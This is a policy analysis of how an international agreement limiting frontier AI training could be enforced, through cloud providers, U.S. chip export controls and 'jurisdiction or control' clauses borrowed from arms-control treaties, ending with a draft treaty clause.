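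Providers also have strong reasons not to use this power. Microsoft earned about $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, almost 11 percent of its revenue, Ámbito reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their own customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so cutting off Anthropic would cost them those sales as well as the rent Anthropic pays them. Milward told the members of Parliament that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. In the Nayara and Khan cases, a government had imposed sanctions first.

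Using several clouds protects a lab against being cut off by one provider. If Amazon closed Anthropic's account, a run on Amazon's machines would stop. Anthropic could resume from a saved copy of the model on another cloud, but Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips need different software, and the company would have to divert chips from other work, such as running its models for customers. It would lose time and money but could probably still train a frontier model.

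Having several suppliers protects a lab much less against a government than against any one supplier. Six of Anthropic's seven suppliers are American, as are OpenAI's best-known suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. The United States could order all of them to refuse a training run on the same day. Nscale, Anthropic's British supplier, could not replace the others. The argument that a cloud provider can stop a training run is therefore more convincing when applied to the provider's home state, though in this example the same state can also give Anthropic orders directly.

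The argument fails for labs that own their data centers. Google, Meta and Musk's xAI train largely on machines they run themselves, so no outside company is watching them, and a government would have to give its orders directly to the lab. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, both trains its own models and rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor it could leave short of computing.

The New York Times reported that a subsidiary of Megaspeed ran the computers Alibaba used in Johor, so Washington would also have had no American operator to call on there. The United States had to rely on its control over chips.

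An agreement could still give a provider's home state the narrower duty of making its cloud companies identify large customers and refuse forbidden training runs, wherever their machines are. This duty would not depend on treating the provider as the lab's controller, a claim that would probably fail under the law of state responsibility. If the United States accepted the duty, it would have to stop a foreign lab's forbidden run on an American cloud in Abu Dhabi, but not the same run by Mistral on its own machines south of Paris.

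## Export controls that follow companies abroad

The United States regulates advanced chips through export rules that apply far beyond its territory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and can punish a foreign company by cutting it off from American goods. BIS has used these powers mostly against China. If the United States promised to forgo frontier AI, it could apply the same methods to its own companies' work abroad and to countries that had promised nothing.

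### The item, the customer and the person

American goods stay under U.S. export rules after they leave the country. If a Dutch company resells an American machine to a buyer in India, it may need a license from Washington. The rules also cover foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25 percent by value.

The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, covers certain goods made abroad with listed American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts and never pass through the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips largely in Taiwan with American software and machines. BIS can therefore require a license when those chips are shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

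BIS has written several versions of the rule, including two for chipmaking in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). It has also claimed authority over Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Huawei designs the Ascend in China, but BIS presumed that American technology or equipment was used to make it.

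The second link is the customer. Since October 2023, an exporter has needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere if the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China. This rule applies to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, even though the subsidiary is incorporated in Singapore. Before November 2026, exporters also needed a license for shipments to about 40 countries, whoever the buyer was, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

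The third link is the person who receives the technology. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, their employer may need the same license it would need to email the design to Shanghai. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreigners for this purpose. A similar rule, with some exceptions, applies when an engineer in London shows controlled American technology to an Indian colleague there.

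A Chinese developer can get around the customer test by working through a company it does not own. The direct product rule is much harder to get around because almost all the best AI chips depend on American technology.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In President Biden's last week in office, BIS extended the direct product rule to finished models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, combined worldwide licensing of advanced chips with a new control on model weights. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It also applied to weights produced abroad if the developer had used chips subject to American export controls.

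An Emirati company that had trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed a license from Washington to send the weights to its office in India, even though the company and both locations were foreign. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies would have had easier terms.

The rule did not forbid the training itself, and it applied only to weights that the developer kept private. A developer could have escaped it by publishing the weights, which would have spread the model much further than a transfer to India.

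Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS formally removed the control on weights and the direct product rule attached to it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Nobody tested whether other governments would have accepted an American claim over models trained on their territory.

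### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's newest models. The administration lifted the order on June 30.

Like the deemed-export rule, the order depended on a person's nationality, but it covered more. A deemed export normally happens when a foreigner receives technology or source code, whereas someone who asks Claude a question receives an answer and the weights stay on the company's servers. Read literally, the order also covered permanent residents of the United States, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover.

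The controls treated a French engineer in San Francisco the same way as a French customer in Paris. Anthropic's researchers in London who lacked American citizenship could not use their own company's best models, although they could presumably still use older ones.

Other countries, including close allies such as Britain, had in effect forgone the use of two frontier models for eighteen days without promising to. The order did not stop American staff from training the next model.

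Washington could impose the ban quickly because one American company controlled access to the models. It could not have done the same with LLaMA or any other model whose weights are already on computers around the world.

### The 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS used to advise companies that selling computing time was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rented them in Southeast Asia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, restricts these rentals. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to a BIS press release (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sees this unusual arrangement as a sign that the government was split over whether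 to issue the rule.

The rule works as follows:

1. A supplier that wants to send advanced chips to a foreign data center must find out who the data center's customers are and who owns or controls them.
2. The supplier needs a license if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.
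3. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.
4. If a data center takes on restricted customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a license. The chips do not have to move, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer.

Using a middleman does not necessarily get a Chinese company around the controls. Holland & Knight explains that BIS also counts computing power that an unrestricted customer uses to train a model for a Chinese company. BIS expects suppliers to check who owns and controls their customers, which could expose a subsidiary that a Chinese group has spun off only on paper.

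### What 758 chips can train

BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824, and the limit is equivalent to roughly 758 H100s.

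At full speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, the rate falls to 3 × 10¹⁷, and a run takes the following time:

| Operations | Comparison | Time on 758 H100s at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Training ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 39 days |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | Belfield's estimate for GPT-4 | 2.1 years |
| 10²⁶ | Threshold in the 2025 rule on weights | 10.6 years |

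A Chinese company could therefore rent computers without triggering the new rule and still train a model at the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in less than six weeks, but it could not realistically train a frontier model. The 36,000 B200 chips that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia have 108 times the permitted performance and could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days at the same efficiency.

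The threshold limits the rate of computation but not the total. This is convenient for officials, who can count chips more easily than operations, but a developer could keep the chips for a year or rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centers. Twenty-one such sites could together perform 10²⁶ operations in six months. If the developer connected them to train one model, though, they would probably count as "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole.

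The January 2025 rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new limit. The comparison is loose, because the older figure applied to shipments and the new one applies to the total access that restricted companies have at a site. Two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would together exceed the new limit.

### Gaps in the 2026 rule

A data center can serve restricted companies without a license if the chips run only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that picks the next video on TikTok, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A tenant could claim to run such a system but train a language model instead, and an operator that supplies only the building and power would find it hard to tell.

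The National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported. A Chinese company that needs a licensed supplier in Johor could therefore rent computing capacity in Virginia without triggering the new rule.

The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. A foreign operator would also have difficulty challenging the rule in an American court, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

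BIS also maintains that some rentals were already illegal under the October 2023 rule. It reads the rule as requiring a license if a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advised violators to report themselves, but Morrison Foerster considers its claims about past deals contestable.

Data centers that already rented large amounts of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. BIS will decide case by case. Legal 500 notes that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

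Under the other main change, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling to prohibited users. They are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and they send BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore get chips more easily than its Malaysian competitor. Over time, this could give American companies more of the region's computing power and make it easier for Washington to give orders there.

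Shipments to the United Arab Emirates usually need a license, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval, and some users are approved in advance.

### The suspended affiliates rule and China's version

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that American suppliers may not serve without a license. In the past, a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies.

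For the new rule, BIS followed a method that the Treasury uses for sanctions. A holding company at least half owned by a listed company counts as restricted, and so does any firm in which the holding company owns at least half the shares. Two 60 percent stakes in a row would therefore trigger the restrictions, even though multiplying them gives an economic share of only 36 percent.

The affiliates rule immediately affected Nexperia because the Dutch chipmaker's owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. The Dutch minister issued his order against Nexperia one day after the rule appeared. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia's chief executive would probably have to go if the company wanted an exemption. The minister denied acting under American pressure. Whatever his reasons, the rule gave the Netherlands an incentive to separate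 Nexperia from its Chinese owner.

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, Washington agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year, until November 9, 2026 (BIS 2025). BIS has since extended the suspension, according to a list of new regulations in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is separate, so the headquarters test still applies to Chinese tenants abroad.

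China has copied much of this approach. In October 2025, its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese license to export certain magnets and other materials made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. In a rule resembling the American direct product rule, it also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. It extended its restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on its export control lists. The ministry would individually review applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

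In November 2025, China suspended these rules for a year as part of the same truce. If both countries fully enforced such rules, a company in a third country could need permission from the United States for its chips and from China for the materials in its other equipment. Either government could delay its data center.

### Fruehauf and the Siberian pipeline

Other governments have resisted American attempts to control companies on their territory since long before AI. In 1965 Fruehauf-France, a French trailer maker two-thirds owned by an American company, had a contract to supply trailers that the buyer planned to send to China. The US Treasury ordered the parent to stop the deal. The parent told the subsidiary to cancel, but the French minority directors went to court.

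A French commercial court put a temporary administrator in charge of the company so that it could complete the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment, reasoning that cancellation could ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury then dropped the matter on the ground that the American parent no longer controlled the subsidiary. Sixty years later, a Dutch court used a similar method to remove Nexperia from Wingtech's control.

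The largest dispute began after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned American exports of equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made such equipment under license with American technology. The extension relied on corporate ownership and the origin of technology, as BIS does now.

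European governments wanted both the gas and the pipeline contracts. The European Community protested that the ban violated international law. Britain ordered several companies to ignore the ban under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. Dresser France shipped them, and the United States retaliated by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

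The clearest judicial answer came in September 1982 from the District Court in The Hague. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, had agreed to sell a French buyer equipment for use in the Soviet Union, and then refused to deliver because of the American ban. The judge went through the possible legal grounds for the ban:

- Nationality gave the United States no authority over Sensor, because it was a Dutch company under Dutch law.
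- The sale did not threaten American security in a way that would justify regulating it abroad.
- The sale had no direct and unlawful effects on American territory.

The judge ordered Sensor to deliver. The ruling came from a lower court in urgent proceedings and binds no other country. Still, its reasoning on nationality fits the International Law Commission's later approach, which starts from the state that incorporated a company.

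The Sensor case also reveals a weakness in any American promise to control subsidiaries abroad. If customers had paid a Dutch subsidiary of Google for a training run, a Dutch judge might order the subsidiary to finish it, even if Congress had forbidden the run. Alphabet could replace the subsidiary's directors, but a court can replace directors too, as the Fruehauf case shows.

### Do blocking statutes work?

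A blocking statute forbids companies to obey specified foreign rules. Britain's 1980 Act lets ministers impose such bans. The European Union adopted its own statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and updated it in 2018 after President Trump restored sanctions on Iran. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue firms that help carry out certain foreign restrictions against them.

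The European statute could not keep large companies in Iran. The French oil company Total gave up a major Iranian gas project in 2018, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing. The EU could promise that European courts would not enforce American judgments against Total, but it could not replace those banks.

An AI developer would depend on the United States even more heavily. If Malaysia ordered a local operator to keep serving Alibaba after BIS had refused a license, the machines would keep working and Alibaba could finish a run already under way. But the operator would lose access to new chips and probably its American customers. If the operator obeyed Washington instead, Alibaba might sue it in a Chinese court under the 2021 law, provided the court treated the American rule as a restriction the law covers.

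A blocking statute would work better for a state that already had many chips, or for a developer that could use Chinese ones. In 1982 European companies had equipment ready to deliver and the skills to make more, but few states have the equipment for frontier AI or the skills to make it.

### Power over companies and responsibility for them

If the United States claims the right to stop a data center in Johor from renting chips to Alibaba, other governments may argue that it should also be responsible for American companies that train models abroad.

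The argument is strong against one excuse, that a state had no means of stopping its companies abroad. If the United States had promised that its companies would forgo frontier AI, and Google trained a model through a Norwegian subsidiary, American officials could not plausibly make that excuse. BIS could adapt the November 2026 rule to cover companies headquartered in the United States instead of China.

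But a government is often allowed to regulate conduct without having any duty to do so. If authority over chips automatically made a government responsible for their use, the United States would be responsible for nearly every frontier training run on Nvidia chips, including Mistral's runs in France. France would also have reason to object, because accepting that idea would concede Washington's authority over a French company in a French data center.

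A duty based on the ultimate parent would be narrower. The United States would answer for Google's Norwegian subsidiary, and France would answer for Mistral. American officials would find it hard to dismiss such a duty as unworkable, because they already apply the same test to Chinese companies.

For now, the export rules do little to stop American companies from training frontier models abroad. The American data center company that needs no license for Malaysia can rent its chips there to an American lab. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that President Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, but it is unclear what policy, if any, will follow.

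### Making other states forgo without consent

The United States could also use chip exports to impose limits on states that had never agreed to them. If BIS refused a license to any foreign data center that hosted a training run above 10²⁶ operations, Thailand would in practice forgo such runs without having promised to. It would have no vote on the limit and no right to inspect American labs, and Washington could exempt its own companies or cancel the rule without asking anyone.

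Belfield's proposed "NPT for AI" would also use access to chips as pressure, but a state would at least decide whether to join and would know which standard it had to meet.

BIS could answer that a seller may attach conditions to a dangerous product, and that Thailand is free not to buy it. This is reasonable for new chips, but less convincing for an operator that now needs a license to keep its customers, having bought its machines when BIS advised that renting them out was not an export. BIS has threatened countries as well as companies. Countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a worse status in the American export system.

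Malaysia's government has officially advised operators to comply with the American rules, a position somewhere between consent and submission. It had its own reasons, including the investment it would lose if chip shipments stopped. But it owes no other state a duty to keep giving this advice and could withdraw it.

American export rules have also changed too often to replace an international promise. BIS abandoned the 2025 rule on weights four months after publishing it, and suspended the affiliates rule after six weeks. A foreign government that closed its own frontier program because the United States was restricting everyone else's could see those restrictions lifted within months.

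## The phrase "jurisdiction or control" in arms-control treaties

A treaty's wording usually lasts for decades, so its drafters have to decide at the start whose conduct it covers. Most arms-control treaties do this with some version of the phrase "jurisdiction or control". Diplomats chose the phrase mainly with government weapons programs in mind, but governments have since had to apply it to private factories, a multinational company and foreign armies.

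### The wording of five treaties

| Treaty | Places and activities covered | People and companies covered elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article III | Peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere" | No separate rule |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IV | "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" | No separate rule |
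| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Articles I and VII | Territory, other places under the state's jurisdiction, and places under its control | Its citizens |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), Articles I and III | "any place under its jurisdiction or control" | Its citizens |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997), Article 9 | Territory under the state's jurisdiction or control | "Persons" under its jurisdiction or control |

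These treaties bind different states. All but four states take part in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). The United States has declined to join the Mine Ban Convention, however, and its Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999. The test-ban treaty is still not in force because 44 specific states must ratify it first. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counted eight that had not, and Russia withdrew its ratification later in 2023.

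Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to let inspectors check all their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA, which carries out the inspections, describes this as a move away from arrangements for single facilities. If an AI agreement took the same approach, a state would have to declare every large data center under its jurisdiction or control, not just the ones it chose to offer.

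The International Law Commission (2001) explained "territory", "jurisdiction" and "control" in a commentary on preventing harm across borders, such as pollution from a factory near a border. The Commission treats an activity's location in a state's territory as conclusive evidence of that state's jurisdiction. If several states claim authority over an activity, the one where it takes place normally has priority. The main exception is a foreign ship passing through coastal waters, for which the ship's home state is responsible.

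Jurisdiction extends the duty to activities outside a state's territory that international law authorizes it to regulate, most commonly those on its ships at sea. When two states have jurisdiction over the same activity, each must comply separately, and they must act jointly where appropriate.

"Control" covers places where a state has power but no legal right. The Commission's example is South Africa, which stayed in Namibia after the United Nations had ended its right to govern there. In this sense, neither a parent company's hold over its subsidiary nor a cloud provider's hold over a customer is "control". The Commission was not writing about weapons, and its draft articles do not bind states, so the drafters of an AI agreement could use the word more broadly if they said so in the text.

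### Why the Chemical Weapons Convention omits companies abroad

Article VII, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives each member these duties:

- It must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids to states. It must back the ban with criminal law.
- It must not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control.
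- It must extend its criminal law to forbidden activity anywhere in the world by "natural persons", meaning human beings, who have its nationality.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to apply the ban to companies, as "legal persons", on its own territory, but the duty to punish nationals for what they do abroad does not cover companies. If a German chemical company opened a subsidiary in a state outside the convention and hired only local people, who then made nerve gas, Article VII would not require Germany to prosecute the subsidiary or anyone working there.

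Article I narrows this gap because it also forbids helping, encouraging or inducing anyone to make chemical weapons. If managers in Germany ordered the work or paid for it, they and the parent company would be breaking the ban in Germany. Only a subsidiary with its own money and managers would fall completely outside the ban. Few AI subsidiaries are that independent. DeepMind Technologies, for example, earns all its revenue from other companies in the Alphabet group.

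The convention does not explain why it leaves companies out. One likely reason is that states agree fairly well on who their citizens are but not on which companies are theirs, as the tests in *Barcelona Traction* and Article 9 illustrate. Criminal law was probably another obstacle. The duty requires states to extend "penal legislation", and in many countries companies could not be held criminally liable. France introduced criminal liability for companies only in 1994, and Germany still punishes them with administrative fines.

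The negotiators may also have thought it enough to cover individuals, since a company can act only through people. That assumption is reasonable for a weapons plant run by a few experts from one country, but weaker for a frontier lab with staff from thirty countries, because each government would be obliged to prosecute only its own citizens and the company could replace them.

### What states have done about companies

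In the 1980s a German firm, Imhausen-Chemie, helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta and disguised the work as a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong. In 1990 a German court sentenced the firm's head to five years in prison for export and tax offenses. That November a new German weapons law extended criminal penalties to acts abroad by German citizens (Pearson and Sims 1998, *National Implementation Measures*).

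In 1991, following an American proposal, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention invited each state to consider applying its laws under the convention to its citizens abroad. Their Seventh Review Conference, in 2011, called for laws that also apply to "legal persons possessing their nationality", if a state's constitution allows it. The conference did not define a company's nationality. Its declaration is also a weaker commitment than a treaty article, since a state can claim that its constitution prevents such laws.

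Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 goes further than the Chemical Weapons Convention requires by making it a crime for British citizens, and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, to make chemical weapons anywhere. Because the Act covers companies by place of incorporation, a British company's foreign subsidiary is outside it, although the British parent commits a crime if it takes part. The American law on chemical weapons applies abroad to "nationals of the United States", a term defined in immigration law to mean people, not companies.

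In 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit non-state actors, including companies, from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It applies even to states that never joined the treaties on these weapons, but it does not specify how far abroad the prohibition must reach.

Many governments have done little to carry out these duties. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its members rely on reports from one another. Pearson and Sims found that by June 1992 fewer than twenty states had responded to a new request for information about their laws, and some of those had only ticked a box for "nothing to declare". In 1991, two researchers tried to count the earlier submissions, but United Nations staff in New York had mislaid the file.

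### Inspections of private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked much better with private industry, mainly because a chemical plant stays in one place. According to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide by a London group that specializes in treaty verification, each state must make sure that toxic chemicals serve only peaceful purposes within its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. In practice this means:

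1. A company that makes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical reports it to an office called the national authority. A checklist from the OPCW, the organization that runs the convention, tells legislators to make these reports compulsory for people and companies.
2. The national authority sends a declaration to the OPCW.
3. Inspectors from the OPCW visit some of the declared sites, about 240 in a normal year.

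Phosgene was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare its production. A site that makes more than 200 tonnes is also subject to inspection, with five days' notice and a limit of 24 hours per visit.

The state where a plant is located declares it, regardless of who owns it. If the German company BASF makes phosgene in Louisiana, the United States declares the site, and Germany declares an American company's plant on the Elbe. This avoids disputes about corporate nationality. The rule works because a plant's equipment, chemicals, staff and most of its records are in one place, whereas an AI company can train a model in Malaysia and keep the records and staff in China.

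In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and recommend the OPCW as the model for an AI inspectorate, particularly for its dealings with industry. They expect hiring to be difficult. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier lab may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

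Companies accept inspectors more easily if their trade secrets are safe and their competitors face the same checks. The United States has no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to open its civilian nuclear plants to inspectors, but in 1967 it offered to. In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), Colin Powell, then secretary of state, called the offer critical to persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty, because it showed that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage.

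Under the same American offer, the United States can exclude activities with direct national security significance, and it alone decides which ones qualify. In nuclear energy, this exception mostly separates power stations from weapons work. But Google sells related AI models to consumers and to the Pentagon, so a similar exception for AI could keep inspectors out of much of an American lab.

The agreement that Powell presented also covers research. The United States must declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, specifically authorizes or controls, even if no nuclear material is involved. Under the standard text for other countries, each country must declare such government-backed research anywhere in the world. It need only make reasonable efforts to report private research, and only if that research is in a sensitive field and takes place inside the country. Under a similar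 rule for AI, the United States would not have to report what OpenAI's researchers do in London.

### Urenco, one company in several states

Urenco, the company whose centrifuge designs Khan copied, is probably the closest nuclear parallel to a multinational AI lab. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy companies share the rest. It enriches uranium at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico.

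Each government is responsible for the uranium at European plants on its own territory. The Netherlands accounts for the material at Almelo and Germany for the material at Gronau, and international inspectors check both. Technology can move between countries, so the governments control it and exports jointly. Under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, a committee of the three governments decides these questions unanimously, which means Germany can veto a sale that Britain and the Netherlands want.

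Inspectors had to check centrifuge plants without learning how the centrifuges worked. Operators did not want outsiders in the centrifuge halls, but they could be rearranging the machines there to make uranium for bombs. After several years of talks, the Urenco countries, the United States, Japan and Australia agreed in 1983 to allow a limited number of short-notice visits to the halls. Inspectors can look for changes in the pipework and take samples without studying the machines.

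The New Mexico plant shows that a promise about a technology can still apply when the technology is used in another state. The United States regulates the plant, but a 1992 agreement with the three European governments limits its use to peaceful purposes. American officials have therefore looked for other uranium to fuel the reactors that make tritium, a gas used in nuclear warheads.

States could attach a similar condition to model weights when a lab moves them abroad. But Urenco is an unusually easy case, because two of its three home governments are shareholders and all three signed a treaty about the company before it grew. No government has a comparable position in Google or Anthropic.

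### Weapons on another state's soil

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the copy published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, requires a member state to destroy the chemical weapons it owns, those in any place under its jurisdiction or control, and those it abandoned on another member's territory.

Japan's army left hundreds of thousands of chemical shells in China in 1945. The duty to destroy them falls mainly on Japan, even though China controls the land. Japan pays for the work and supplies the experts, while China provides access and helps on the ground. The original deadline was 2007, but the OPCW's member states have extended it several times, most recently to 2027, partly because nobody knows exactly where all the shells are.

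The phrase was harder to apply to American landmines, because the United States never joined the Mine Ban Convention. Members must destroy mines under their jurisdiction or control, and American forces stored mines at bases in several member states. Norway had the United States remove its mines before Norway's deadline for destroying them. Germany and Japan maintained that the American mines on their soil were not under their jurisdiction or control, and that they therefore had no duty to destroy them.

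The German and Japanese position conflicts with the International Law Commission's view that territory determines jurisdiction, though the Commission accepts that a state sometimes has to yield authority within its borders. A country that hosted a foreign data center under foreign law, as Saudi Arabia has proposed, could make the same argument about training there. To prevent this, an AI agreement could mention territory separately and state that no arrangement with a guest reduces the host's duty.

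In the late 1990s the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which was negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, considered a rule for facilities that one state runs inside another. The state with jurisdiction or control over the facility would have had to give the host state a copy of its declaration. The negotiators had not agreed on the text when the United States rejected the whole inspection system in 2001. An AI agreement could include a similar rule, since a host like Malaysia often does not know what its data-center tenants are doing.

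### Drafting a clause for frontier AI

The simplest draft of an AI treaty would copy Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each party would prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from carrying out a training run above an agreed limit. It would not permit such a run in any place under its control, and it would extend its criminal law to cover such runs by its citizens abroad.

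Suppose a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents chips in Malaysia for a forbidden training run. If Malaysia has joined the treaty, it must stop the run, whoever the tenant is. If only China has joined, it must prosecute any Chinese citizens who take part abroad, but it has no duty to act against the subsidiary. The clause therefore has to cover a state's companies abroad and list the tests for deciding which companies count as its own.

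An engineer in Zurich could start a run on machines in a country outside the agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention ties its ban to the place where development happens, so under that wording Switzerland could argue that the development took place at the data center. The Chemical Weapons Convention ties its ban to people on the state's territory, which fits remote work much better because the engineer is in Switzerland, wherever the chips are. But most of the hundreds of people who contribute to a run don't start it, so the clause should forbid knowingly taking part.

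If a lab completes a forbidden training run and copies the weights to a server in a country outside the agreement, a ban on training does not cover the copy. The duty to destroy abandoned weapons, under which Japan destroys shells it left in China, is a useful model, but a lab that deletes a file may still have other copies of it, which is not possible with a shell. The clause therefore has to forbid people and companies to keep or pass on the weights, wherever the copies are.

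With those changes, the clause might read:

1. Each party shall prohibit and prevent any forbidden training run, or any part of one, on its territory, whoever owns or rents the machines, and in any other place under its jurisdiction or control.
2. Each party shall prohibit anyone on its territory from knowingly taking part in a forbidden run anywhere, including by directing it, paying for it or supplying computing power.
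3. Each party shall apply the same prohibition abroad to its citizens, to companies that have their registration, seat of management or ultimate parent in its territory, and to companies that these control.
4. Each party shall prohibit the same people and companies from keeping, using or transferring the weights that a forbidden run produces.
5. No agreement with another state or a company shall reduce these duties.

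Paragraph 3 is the main addition to the chemical weapons model, and governments would probably resist it most. It would require the United States to stop a Google subsidiary from carrying out a forbidden run in Norway. If Norway had also joined, paragraph 1 would forbid the same run and the two governments would have no dispute. If Norway had not joined, the subsidiary could face the same conflict as Sensor Nederland.

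Paragraph 4 is no use once somebody has published a model's weights. Even for a closed model, inspectors could not confirm that a company had deleted its last copy. At most, they could look for unexplained use of large numbers of chips, which would miss a copy that nobody was running.

### Chips have many uses

The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons depend on materials that inspectors can identify. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and that obtaining them in usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. An inspector who accounts for the material has therefore dealt with most of the danger. AI chips give off nothing that would let an inspector tell a forbidden computing run from a permitted one.

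Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Phosgene is a fairer comparison because it also has legitimate uses, such as making plastic. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows toxic chemicals whose type and quantity fit a peaceful purpose, and inspectors can compare a plant's phosgene with its sales of plastic.

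Even this comparison does not hold for chips. Phosgene is stored in tanks and its buyers keep invoices, but a training run leaves at most logs on the chips, which the tenant could falsify unless the hardware protected them.

Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip devices that distinguish training from the use of existing models. Baker also favors verification through the chips and estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. He thinks this is manageable if states first develop methods that protect the chip users' secrets. Without that technology, a host state could sign paragraph 1 in good faith and still not recognize a breach.

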